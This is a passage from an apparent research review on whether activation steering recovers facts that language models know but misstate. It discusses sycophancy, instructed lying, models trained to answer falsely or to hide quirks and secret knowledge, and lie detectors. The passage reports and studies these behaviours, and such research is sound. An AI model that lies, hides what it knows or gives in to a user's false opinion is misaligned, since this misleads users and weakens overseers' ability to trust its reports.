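Steering corrected 17–20% of the errors and spoiled 1–5% of the right answers. But because right answers were about 20 times as common as errors, it would spoil more answers than it corrected in all three models. The estimates for spoiled answers are rough, since 1% of a test set of 200 is only two answers. The comparison also leaves out any errors of ignorance that the same vector might correct.

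Errors of ignorance affect the total because there are so many of them. Llama-3.1-8B made 7,356, and the vector made for them corrected 4.7%, or about 350. That is more than twice the number of errors despite knowledge that were corrected, which was 141. In the other two models, the ratio is between three and four to one. So although steering works less often on errors of ignorance, a vector with these success rates would make most of its corrections on questions that the unsteered model got wrong all six times.

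### Steering towards "unknown"

A recent experiment by Sadeghi and Becker includes the random control, although their vector had a different purpose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The prompt allowed the models to answer "I don't know". For each question, they collected one greedy answer and five samples, and sorted the greedy answers that were not abstentions into these groups:

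- Correct answers.
- Errors with a reachable answer: the greedy answer was wrong, but at least one sample was correct.
- Uncertain errors: all six answers failed, and the wrong greedy answer came up again in at most two of the five samples.
- Confident errors: all six failed, and the wrong greedy answer came up again in at least four samples.

A small remaining group had the same wrong answer in exactly three samples. The models abstained on 57–78% of all questions and answered 11–21% correctly.

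Sadeghi and Becker computed the vector by subtracting the average activation on questions that got at least one correct answer from the average on questions that got none. The models abstained on 68–92% of the questions that got none, depending on the model. The vector therefore pointed towards "unknown" rather than truth, and Sadeghi and Becker expected it to make the models abstain, not to correct them. They computed it on half of the questions, used it on the other half, and compared it with a random direction that had the same side effect.

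| Group | Direction | Effect | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | "Unknown" | Rise in abstention (points) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors | "Unknown" | Rise in abstention (points) | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors | Random | Rise in abstention (points) | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | "Unknown" | Rise in abstention (points) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Errors with a reachable answer | "Unknown" | Share corrected | 11% | 3% | 3% |
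| Errors with a reachable answer | Random | Share corrected | 6% | 6% | 9% |

The "unknown" vector turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but left nearly all the confident errors in place. Stronger random pushes also changed far more uncertain errors than confident ones. Uncertain answers seem to change under pushes in many directions, but the "unknown" vector was better than random pushes at turning them into abstentions.

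The corrections are more relevant to hidden knowledge, but there were few of them. Only 139 errors had a reachable answer (71 for Llama, 33 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma). The percentages amount to about 10 corrections with the "unknown" vector and about 9 with the random one. Sadeghi and Becker had predicted that the "unknown" vector would correct fewer than 10% of these errors, which held for Qwen and Gemma but not for Llama. They interpret the corrections as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied, not as retrieval of the fact.

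A random push can correct errors because some wrong answers are nearly tied with the right one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.36. Raising the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by just over 11% will change the greedy answer, and some random directions will do that by chance. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.02, the odds have to rise 45-fold. A group that contains only errors also has no right answers for a random push to turn wrong, so some corrections will appear whatever the direction. A truth vector would have to correct clearly more than the 6–9% that the random direction corrected here, and this experiment can't show whether one would.

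Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged before the model answered. In Llama, this kept 65% of the added abstentions on uncertain errors and reduced the loss of correct answers from about 7 points to 2. In Qwen it kept 84%, and the loss fell from 3 points to less than 1. In Gemma it kept 95% but saved few correct answers. A simpler rule that used only the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer did better in Llama by their criteria, and worse in Qwen.

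The probe was more useful for recognising whether the model could reach a correct answer. With abstentions included, it predicted this better than first-token uncertainty did in all three models. The activations therefore contain some information about which questions the model could get right before it starts to answer.

Near ties can't explain every error that a model makes despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues found that models made 9–43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. They tested prompts and methods for abstaining on the high-certainty errors, but not steering. If a truth vector corrected many of these errors, and many more than a random vector did, that would be good evidence that steering does more than settle near ties.

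### Questions the unsteered model misses every time

Corrections seem most impressive when the unsteered model never gave the right answer in any of its samples. However, a handful of samples says little about what a model can produce. If the right answer has probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

As Sadeghi and Becker point out, an answer that a model gives with a probability of 0.05 does not appear in five samples 77% of the time, and an answer with a probability of 0.15 does not appear 44% of the time. Researchers would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of 0.05.

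The sampling temperature also matters. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, as Simhi and colleagues did, squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a question has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the less likely one falls to about 0.003, and five samples would miss it almost 99% of the time.

Simhi and colleagues checked whether their sorting depended on such choices by varying the temperature, the number of samples, the length of the answers and the worked examples. On average, two settings gave the same label to 92–94% of questions, but agreement was only about 80% when one of the two had no worked examples. Even at 92–94% agreement, the labels of several percent of questions depend on the settings. Steering corrected only 5–7% of the errors of ignorance on TriviaQA, so mistakes in sorting could account for many of those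 corrections.

Luck could account for some of the rest. One TriviaQA question asks which ocean the Java Trench belongs to, and there are only five oceans. If steering changed a model's answers to 30% of the questions it didn't know, and a fifth of the new answers happened to be right, it would correct 6% of the errors. Steering with a random vector that changed as many answers would show how much luck contributes. Surface cues, such as an opening denial, are a less likely explanation on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA.

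The model may also have stored the answer in a form that the samples didn't reveal. Asking it to reason first or giving it the options can bring out facts that direct questions don't, and probes have sometimes ranked the right answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples. So the model probably knew the right answer in some of the cases counted as errors of ignorance.

Researchers could narrow down these explanations by recording the probability of the right answer before and after steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiments, mild steering multiplied the odds of the true answer against its most likely rival by up to about 1.8. With only two candidates, an increase of that size corrects the greedy answer only if the right one already has a probability of at least 36%. Five samples would miss an answer with a 36% probability about 11% of the time. To correct an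 error where the right answer starts at 5%, steering would have to multiply its odds by 19. If steering did this on many questions and random vectors did not, near ties and luck would not be enough to explain the corrections.

### Questions the base model misses too

Comparing a steered chat model with its base model tests whether preference training hid knowledge that steering then restored. In the simplest case, the base model answers a question correctly, the chat model gets it wrong, and steering brings the right answer back. If the base model also gets the question wrong, there is no sign that the right answer was available before preference training, so simple restoration can't explain the correction.

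In the original steering results, steering raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 31.6% to 45.1%. LLaMA-7B is a base model, so preference training can't have hidden anything in it.

Alpaca is also informative, although its makers trained it to follow instructions rather than to match human preferences. Steering raised its share of true answers by 34 percentage points. Steering could only restore answers to questions that LLaMA-7B got right and unsteered Alpaca got wrong. Those would be 31.6% of the questions if the two models had no true answers in common, and fewer otherwise. They probably had many in common, because Alpaca is a lightly retrained copy of LLaMA-7B. If three quarters of LLaMA-7B's true answers remained true in Alpaca, steering could have restored answers to only about 8% of the questions, less than a quarter of the gain.

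So most of the gain on TruthfulQA probably didn't come from undoing damage done by later training. But the vector didn't necessarily add facts. The base model may have had the information and repeated a popular falsehood anyway. These scores come from one answer per question, so the base model may have given the right answer in other samples. Near ties, lucky guesses and surface cues can also produce corrections on questions that the base model gets wrong.

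Steering may also draw on something that later training added. Even without steering, Vicuna's share of true answers was 24 points higher than LLaMA-7B's. Fine-tuning may have taught Vicuna new facts, or taught it to use old ones better or to deny popular claims.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for evidence of such changes inside base models and their post-trained versions. They gave the models pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked them to label each statement true or false. While a model processed the false statement, they replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the true statement and measured how far the verdict moved towards "true".

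The activations that affected the verdict were in nearly the same places in the base and later-trained versions of each model. Du and colleagues found that activations from the base model almost always worked when inserted into the later-trained model, but activations from the later-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after later training, which also develops new ones. The truth directions of the two versions were very similar, and a direction from one could steer the other.

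These results make it plausible that facts survive later training and that a truth vector can still act on them. But most of the test statements were simple claims about cities, the sizes of numbers and translations, not facts that a chat model had stopped stating. The failures in the reverse direction are also ambiguous, because later training may have changed how the model encodes facts without adding new ones.

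As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have steered a chat model and scored its base model on the same questions, one by one. Zhan and colleagues come close by listing TruthfulQA results for both Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, but they give only totals. Without steering, the two models had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, 39.5% and 40.2%. They may have answered nearly the same questions correctly, which would leave little for steering to restore, or instruction tuning may have made many right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right.

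A study of this kind would take the questions whose answers steering corrected and count how many the base model had answered correctly. It would have to give the base model many attempts, with worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, base models often continue a question with more text instead of answering it, and the researchers could mistake this for a lack of knowledge.

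## What happens when the model's knowledge is checked before steering?

On TruthfulQA, researchers have to work out afterwards whether the model already knew the correct answers it gave under steering. They can avoid this by first asking each question neutrally and keeping only the ones the model gets right. Then they make the model answer falsely by stating a wrong opinion, telling it to lie, or training it to make mistakes when the prompt contains a certain word. If steering then restores the right answer, it is one the model could already give.

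A right answer to a neutral question can still be a guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 62.5% right, and a fifth of those right answers are guesses (12.5/62.5). Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, would filter out most of these guesses.

Recovering the correct answer is also weaker evidence when a question has fewer options. If there are two options and the user backs the wrong one, a vector that only makes the model contradict the user will recover every answer. With $m$ options, a model that rejects the user's wrong choice and picks at random from the rest recovers $1/(m-1)$ of the correct answers on average, or a third when there are four options. So even when the check shows that the model knew the answer, researchers need controls to find out what the vector did.

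### Sycophancy

A false opinion from the user often makes a model drop a right answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on MMLU questions. When the prompt began with a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the suggested option 63.7% of the time on average. They agreed less often when the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person, so rewording alone reduces the error that steering is supposed to correct.

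In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several steering methods on three chat models. They counted an answer as honest if it matched the option the model chose when the prompt contained no opinion. This checks the model's consistency rather than its knowledge, because the earlier choice could have been wrong. If adding an opinion had no effect, honesty rates would be close to 100%.

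The table gives the honesty rate without steering. The brackets give the lowest and highest rates when steering with an ordinary mean-difference vector at five strengths, some positive and some negative.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about language tasks | 39.0% (13.4–47.6) | 25.6% (23.2–26.8) | 13.6% (11.1–24.7) |
| Feedback | 75.0% (0.9–83.6) | 56.9% (45.7–55.2) | 15.8% (14.9–17.5) |
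| Maths problems | 24.3% (15.7–45.7) | 62.9% (58.1–71.0) | 38.6% (31.8–43.2) |

Llama gave in most often on two of the three sets, and Gemma on the third. Steering helped in some cases but was unreliable. On the feedback questions, steering Qwen in either direction lowered its honesty at every strength tested.

Ordinary steering also often made sycophancy worse. Adding the vector raised the rate of sycophantic answers in 11 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and strength, and subtracting it raised the rate in 6 of 18. So at least a third of the attempts increased sycophancy, whichever sign was meant to reduce it. Some of these increases are tiny, and the percentages imply test sets of only about 40 to 120 questions.

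On the maths problems, the strongest steering in either direction raised Gemma's honest answers from 24.3% to 45.7% and cut sycophantic ones from 57.1% to 18.6%, leaving over a third that were neither. Because steering in opposite directions had the same effect, the gain in honest answers probably comes from disrupting the model's agreement with the user, and is weak evidence of what the steering direction represents.

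Chen and colleagues' own method splits each activation into a part along the 100 or 150 main directions in which sycophantic and honest prompts differ, and a remainder. It then multiplies the first part by $\beta^2$ and the remainder by $\beta$. At the best strength for each model and dataset, this raised honesty by 13.5 points on average, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary vector. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised it by 11.7 points.

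None of these scores shows whether the steered model would also contradict a user who is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tests this for a mean-difference vector. On well-established facts, the model almost never agreed with the false position even without steering, so there was almost nothing to improve. With steering, its agreement with the true position fell by 20%, and it became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. This matches what Luo and colleagues found in most of their forced-choice tests.

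Two other comparisons suggest that such vectors act on the model's manner towards the user. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made vectors for playing a role, such as a critic, worked about as well as a vector built specifically against sycophancy. It used ten random vectors of the same strength as a baseline. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three vectors and a random baseline on MMLU questions where the model had given in to the user. The most effective vector came from replies to which an explicit phrase of agreement or disagreement had been added, such as an apology for the mistake. A vector like this can restore a right answer that the model gave earlier, but perhaps by making the model less agreeable.

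### Instructed lying

When the prompt tells a model to lie, the reason for the false answer is clear. *Representation Engineering* (2023) derived an early honesty direction from prompts that told a model to be honest or dishonest. The direction separated new prompts of the two kinds with over 90% accuracy.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a steering vector built from 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth. One of the lying prompts asks for a description of France's capital but tells the model to say that it is Berlin. Because the prompt supplies the falsehood, a vector could remove the lie just by making the model less likely to follow instructions. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, cites the study as showing that intervening on 12 of 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the level of the model's ordinary errors.

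*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) builds the knowledge check into the test. Researchers ask the model neutrally what it believes, then pressure it to lie, and compare the two answers. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. That gain equals 59% of the answers that weren't honest before steering. The share of lies that changed back to the model's stated belief could be lower, because a model can also stop lying by dodging the question. MASK tracks evasive replies separately, so researchers can calculate that share.

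In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) applied a stricter check in a test set for lie detectors. They kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts to make it lie. They warn that some prompts, such as those involving role-play, may lead the model to sincerely believe the false answer.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model is lying or confused. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected cases where models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. About a quarter of the labels changed on review because of this difficulty. A neutral question shows what the model can say under a different prompt, but not what it represents while giving the false answer.

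### Models trained to answer falsely

Researchers have more control if they train the falsehood into the model themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so a model should call "23 + 45 = 78" false for Alice and true for Bob.

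Alice's questions serve as the knowledge check. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. The best probe separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Alice's correct labels scored 0.87, the upper bound, and one trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, the lower bound. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between the two bounds, although the models were giving Bob's answers.

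This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while answering falsely, but doing so may be harder in tasks other than addition. The model probably has to work out the right sum before it can recognise Bob's wrong one. It wouldn't need to work out the right answer first in a task where Bob assumes that the largest city is the capital, but the models didn't learn Bob's errors in that task well enough to give a clear result.

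Mallen and colleagues also ran a small intervention experiment. They replaced each activation $h$ with its mirror image along the probe's direction $w$, a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h - 2\langle h - \mu_h,\, w\rangle\, w$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the average activation. An activation on the "true" side of the average moves the same distance to the "false" side, and vice versa. Mean-difference directions changed the models' outputs much more than directions from the other probes did, which agrees with the steering results on LLaMA-7B. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes had been best at finding the truth in Bob's prompts.

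The experiment scored the outputs against Bob's labels, so it measures how far the models stopped answering like Bob, not whether they recovered knowledge. On a yes-or-no question, reversing Bob's answer gives the truth when he and Alice disagree and a falsehood when they agree. A vector that restored knowledge would correct the answers where they disagree and leave the rest unchanged. Comparing the two groups requires no new models, because both sets of labels already exist.

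More recent work tests steering on models trained to hide quirks. According to *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, honesty steering raised the share of quirks revealed from 40% to 85%. A useful control would be to steer ordinary models the same way and count how often they report quirks they don't have.

It is also unclear whether such models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of existing models and found limited evidence that they do. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to represent it as green, or might produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning contains the hidden belief. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when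 asked.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids artificial training by using Qwen3 models that state falsehoods about censored topics but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. Asking the same model to judge its own answers detected the false ones well. As with the Volvo question, a model can recognise an error that it makes when writing an answer.

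### Where is the right answer lost?

Steering could recover an answer that the model computes and then discards, or it could return the model to a state in which it computes an answer it otherwise would not. To tell these apart, researchers apply the model's final decoding step to an activation from a middle layer and see which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

Wang and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they rescaled the score $l_x$ of each option $x$ to a number between 0 and 1, where $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four options' scores:

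$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

An option gets 1 if it has the highest score at that layer and 0 if it has the lowest. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. By about layer 19 of 32, the model favoured the right answer if the prompt was neutral and the user's answer if the prompt contained an opinion. With an opinion in the prompt, the model never strongly preferred the right answer at any layer.

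This result fits an account in which the opinion keeps the model from forming a preference for the right answer, whereas the title *When Truth Is Overridden* suggests that the model first reaches the truth and then suppresses it. Neither account is certain, because the middle layers may hold the answer in a form that the final decoding step can't read. The probes on quirky models did find the truth in those layers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reduces this decoding problem by fitting a separate translation for each layer before decoding it.

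Wang and colleagues also took an activation from the neutral run and used it to replace the corresponding one in the run that included the user's opinion. Llama's sycophancy fell by 36%. But they did this at layer 32, Llama's last layer, with an activation from the same question. The activation may therefore have carried over the neutral run's answer, which a fixed steering vector can't do.

Pandey's evidence for an override comes from twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each, many of the heads that responded most strongly to the difference between true and false statements were also among those that responded most strongly to whether a user's opinion was right. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% and 70%). Silencing random heads with outputs of similar size did not have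 the same effect. When Gemma resists a user, it therefore seems to use a signal that something is wrong. This is some evidence of the use that Herrmann and Levinstein require for belief.

The evidence that silencing leaves knowledge intact is weaker for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was 50% both before and after. If half of the statements were true, that is no better than guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose. In Gemma-2-2B, the decoded difference peaked in the middle layers at more than twice its final size, which would be expected if later layers overrode it. In Llama-3.1-70B, the middle layers showed no such excess. Overriding may therefore be common in small models, while large ones may come to agree in some other way.

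### What does preference training change?

If preference training taught models to hide what they know, sycophancy should be low before it and high afterwards. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. One of their benchmarks takes questions that the model has answered correctly and measures how often it switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. The base models switched in 59–78% of cases. The rate was 51–61% after instruction training and 45–64% after preference training.

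Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the two benchmarks about opinions and personal advice, most of the increase in sycophancy came earlier, when developers trained the models on example conversations. So for these models, steering that reduces sycophancy can't simply be undoing the effects of preference training.

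Preference training can still change what a model reports without changing its internal signals much. Pandey trained two models to resist false opinions, which cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on sycophancy remained about as good at detecting false statements as before, and training on neutral preferences made almost no difference to it. Zephyr-7B, made from Mistral-7B by preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B, but its overall rankings of important heads for sycophancy and for false statements matched each other about as closely as Mistral-7B's did.

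These results suggest that what the model reports changed, rather than what it represents, at least for the general signal that a statement is wrong. They are weaker evidence about individual facts, because training could alter what a model represents about one medicine or one historical event while the same heads and probes still work.

### From staged errors to ordinary ones

The experiments that check a model's knowledge before steering show that a model can give a false answer to a question it is able to answer correctly, and that an intervention can sometimes make it give the correct answer instead. They don't show how often ordinary wrong answers are to questions the model is able to answer correctly.

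In the staged cases, researchers know what caused the error, and steering may work by cancelling that cause. A vector that weakens the effect of "I believe the answer is B" has nothing to cancel when a model gets a question wrong without such a statement in the prompt. Some TruthfulQA questions may fall in between, since "What happens if you smash a mirror?" suggests that something will happen, but most ordinary factual questions contain no such hint.

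The neutral check also selects facts that are easy for the model to produce. Ordinary errors occur without any pressure to lie, so the model is likely to find the relevant facts harder to produce, if it has them at all. Recovery rates from sycophancy or instructed lying are therefore probably too high as estimates for ordinary errors. Errors that models make despite knowing the answer are more like sycophancy and instructed lying, because a change of prompt causes them too.

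Probe results give some reason to expect transfer. In three models, Pandey's sycophancy probes detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, though in a fourth the AUROC was only 0.61. Researchers could test whether steering also transfers by building a vector from staged errors, confirming that it passes the controls on those errors, and then applying it unchanged to ordinary wrong answers. If it corrected many of them, a tendency to contradict the user or disobey the prompt would not explain the corrections well, because the prompts would contain no false opinion or instruction to resist.

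### Why failed steering doesn't show ignorance

Chen and colleagues' results include a clear case of steering failing on answers the model could give. On the claims about language tasks, Qwen's honesty rate never rose above 26.8% at any listed strength of the ordinary vector, but it reached 61.0% with eight worked examples in the prompt. An answer counted as "honest" if it matched the option Qwen chose without an opinion in the prompt, so the failure came from the vector or its settings.

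Steering can fail because researchers choose the wrong layer, push too hard, or use a direction along which the model doesn't represent the fact. In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, interventions in early layers left the models answering at random, probably because the altered activations were unlike any the models normally compute.

Other methods may also succeed where steering fails. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use specific knowledge while denying that they had it, then compared ways of eliciting it. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to activations. Failure to detect a belief is no better evidence of ignorance than failure to steer. On the models with verified beliefs, Cooney and colleagues found that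 the median accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is guessing.

How much a failure tells us depends on how often the method works when the model does know the answer. On TriviaQA, the steering that Simhi and colleagues tested corrected roughly 17% of errors made despite knowledge and 6% of errors made from ignorance. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the model knows a certain answer, and steering fails to correct it. The probability that the model knows it becomes

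$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.83}{0.5 \times 0.83 + 0.5 \times 0.94} \approx 0.47$$

so the failure has told us almost nothing. If a method recovered 95% of known answers and never produced unknown ones, the same failure would lower the probability to about 5%. Researchers can estimate these rates by first running the method on facts of similar difficulty that they have confirmed the model knows.
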